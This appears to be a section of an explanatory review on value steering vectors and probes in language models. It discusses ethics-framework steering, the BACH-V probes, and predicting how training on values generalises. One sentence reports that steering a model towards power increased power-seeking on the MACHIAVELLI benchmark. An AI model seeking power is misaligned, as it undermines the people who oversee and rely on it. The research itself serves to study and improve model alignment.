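Xu and Sun tested steering vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework. In all three models, prompts for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's. But the vectors for the two frameworks moved both scores alike, and their average specificity stayed below 1/12, the smallest difference they considered useful. At the highest strength in the main experiment, between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs of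 vectors produced identical replies, so the result doesn't depend only on the judge.

As in the example of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the two frameworks' vectors had a large component in common. The component that distinguished them made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared component was close to the direction for a request to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Subtracting this shared component before comparing angles can reveal a real difference between the vectors. But CAA adds the original vectors, which still contain it, so a good fit with Schwartz's circle doesn't show that CAA's steering is specific.

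The problem affects some vectors less than others. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less of their direction, and each moved replies towards its own tone. Some value vectors probably have distinct effects too. On MACHIAVELLI, a test that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour, Han and colleagues found that steering towards power increased power-seeking, while steering towards benevolence reduced it. If both vectors only made the model express values more emphatically, they wouldn't have opposite effects. A developer should run this kind of comparison for each pair of values that a service needs to distinguish.

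### From abstract descriptions to concrete cases

A vector that represents a value should also work on texts unlike those used to build it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten values from a different list, including equality, curiosity and courage. They trained linear probes to estimate how relevant each token is to a value, using abstract passages about what the value means, and then applied the probes to concrete stories and to reasoning about decisions.

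In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. A probe for curiosity should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" never appears. Across six models, probes gave higher scores to stories and reasoning about the value they were meant to detect than to those about other values. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the value's name.

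Zhang and colleagues also steered models along the probes' directions. This changed whether the models judged a concrete event relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but had no clear effect on whether they judged an abstract passage relevant. The team suggests that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside the model.

A simpler explanation is that the abstract passages left little room for change. Most were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas the team had removed the most clear-cut concrete cases. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.6%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the test with abstract passages that the models find ambiguous.

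### Predicting the side effects of training

Vectors can also help predict what happens when a developer trains a model on a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained four models on each of 49 values separately, using two training methods, and measured how closely each trained model followed all 66 values.

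For this they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model followed a value in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training and $a'$ after it, the effect is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \;\text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model follows honesty in 60% of the scenarios. If training on kindness raises this to 80%, the effect on honesty is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, because training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If the share instead falls to 30%, the effect is −0.5.

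The team then tested whether similar representations of two values predict a positive effect of one on the other. The best representations came from the model's activations as it read examples of the value in use, and their similarities correlated with the training effects at 0.45. Similarities between text embeddings of written descriptions of the values correlated at only 0.05. The same kind of embedding did much better on examples of behaviour, though still worse than the best activation methods. Only part of the improvement therefore comes from using activations, since representing a value through the behaviour it leads to also helps.

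This is stronger evidence than successful steering that the vectors contain information about values, because the team built the vectors before training and tested them on a different outcome. The similarities between values were also much the same across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into its conversations and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors were better at returning to their values (a correlation of 0.43), but similarity between the values' descriptions had no significant relationship with this ability. A developer choosing between sets of values could therefore compare their vectors before training.

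The predictions are still rough. A similarity measure gives one score for each pair of values, but training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse. This limits any such measure to a correlation of about 0.89 with the actual effects, and the best methods reached only about half of that. The predictions can help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but the developer still needs to test the trained model on every value that matters to the service.
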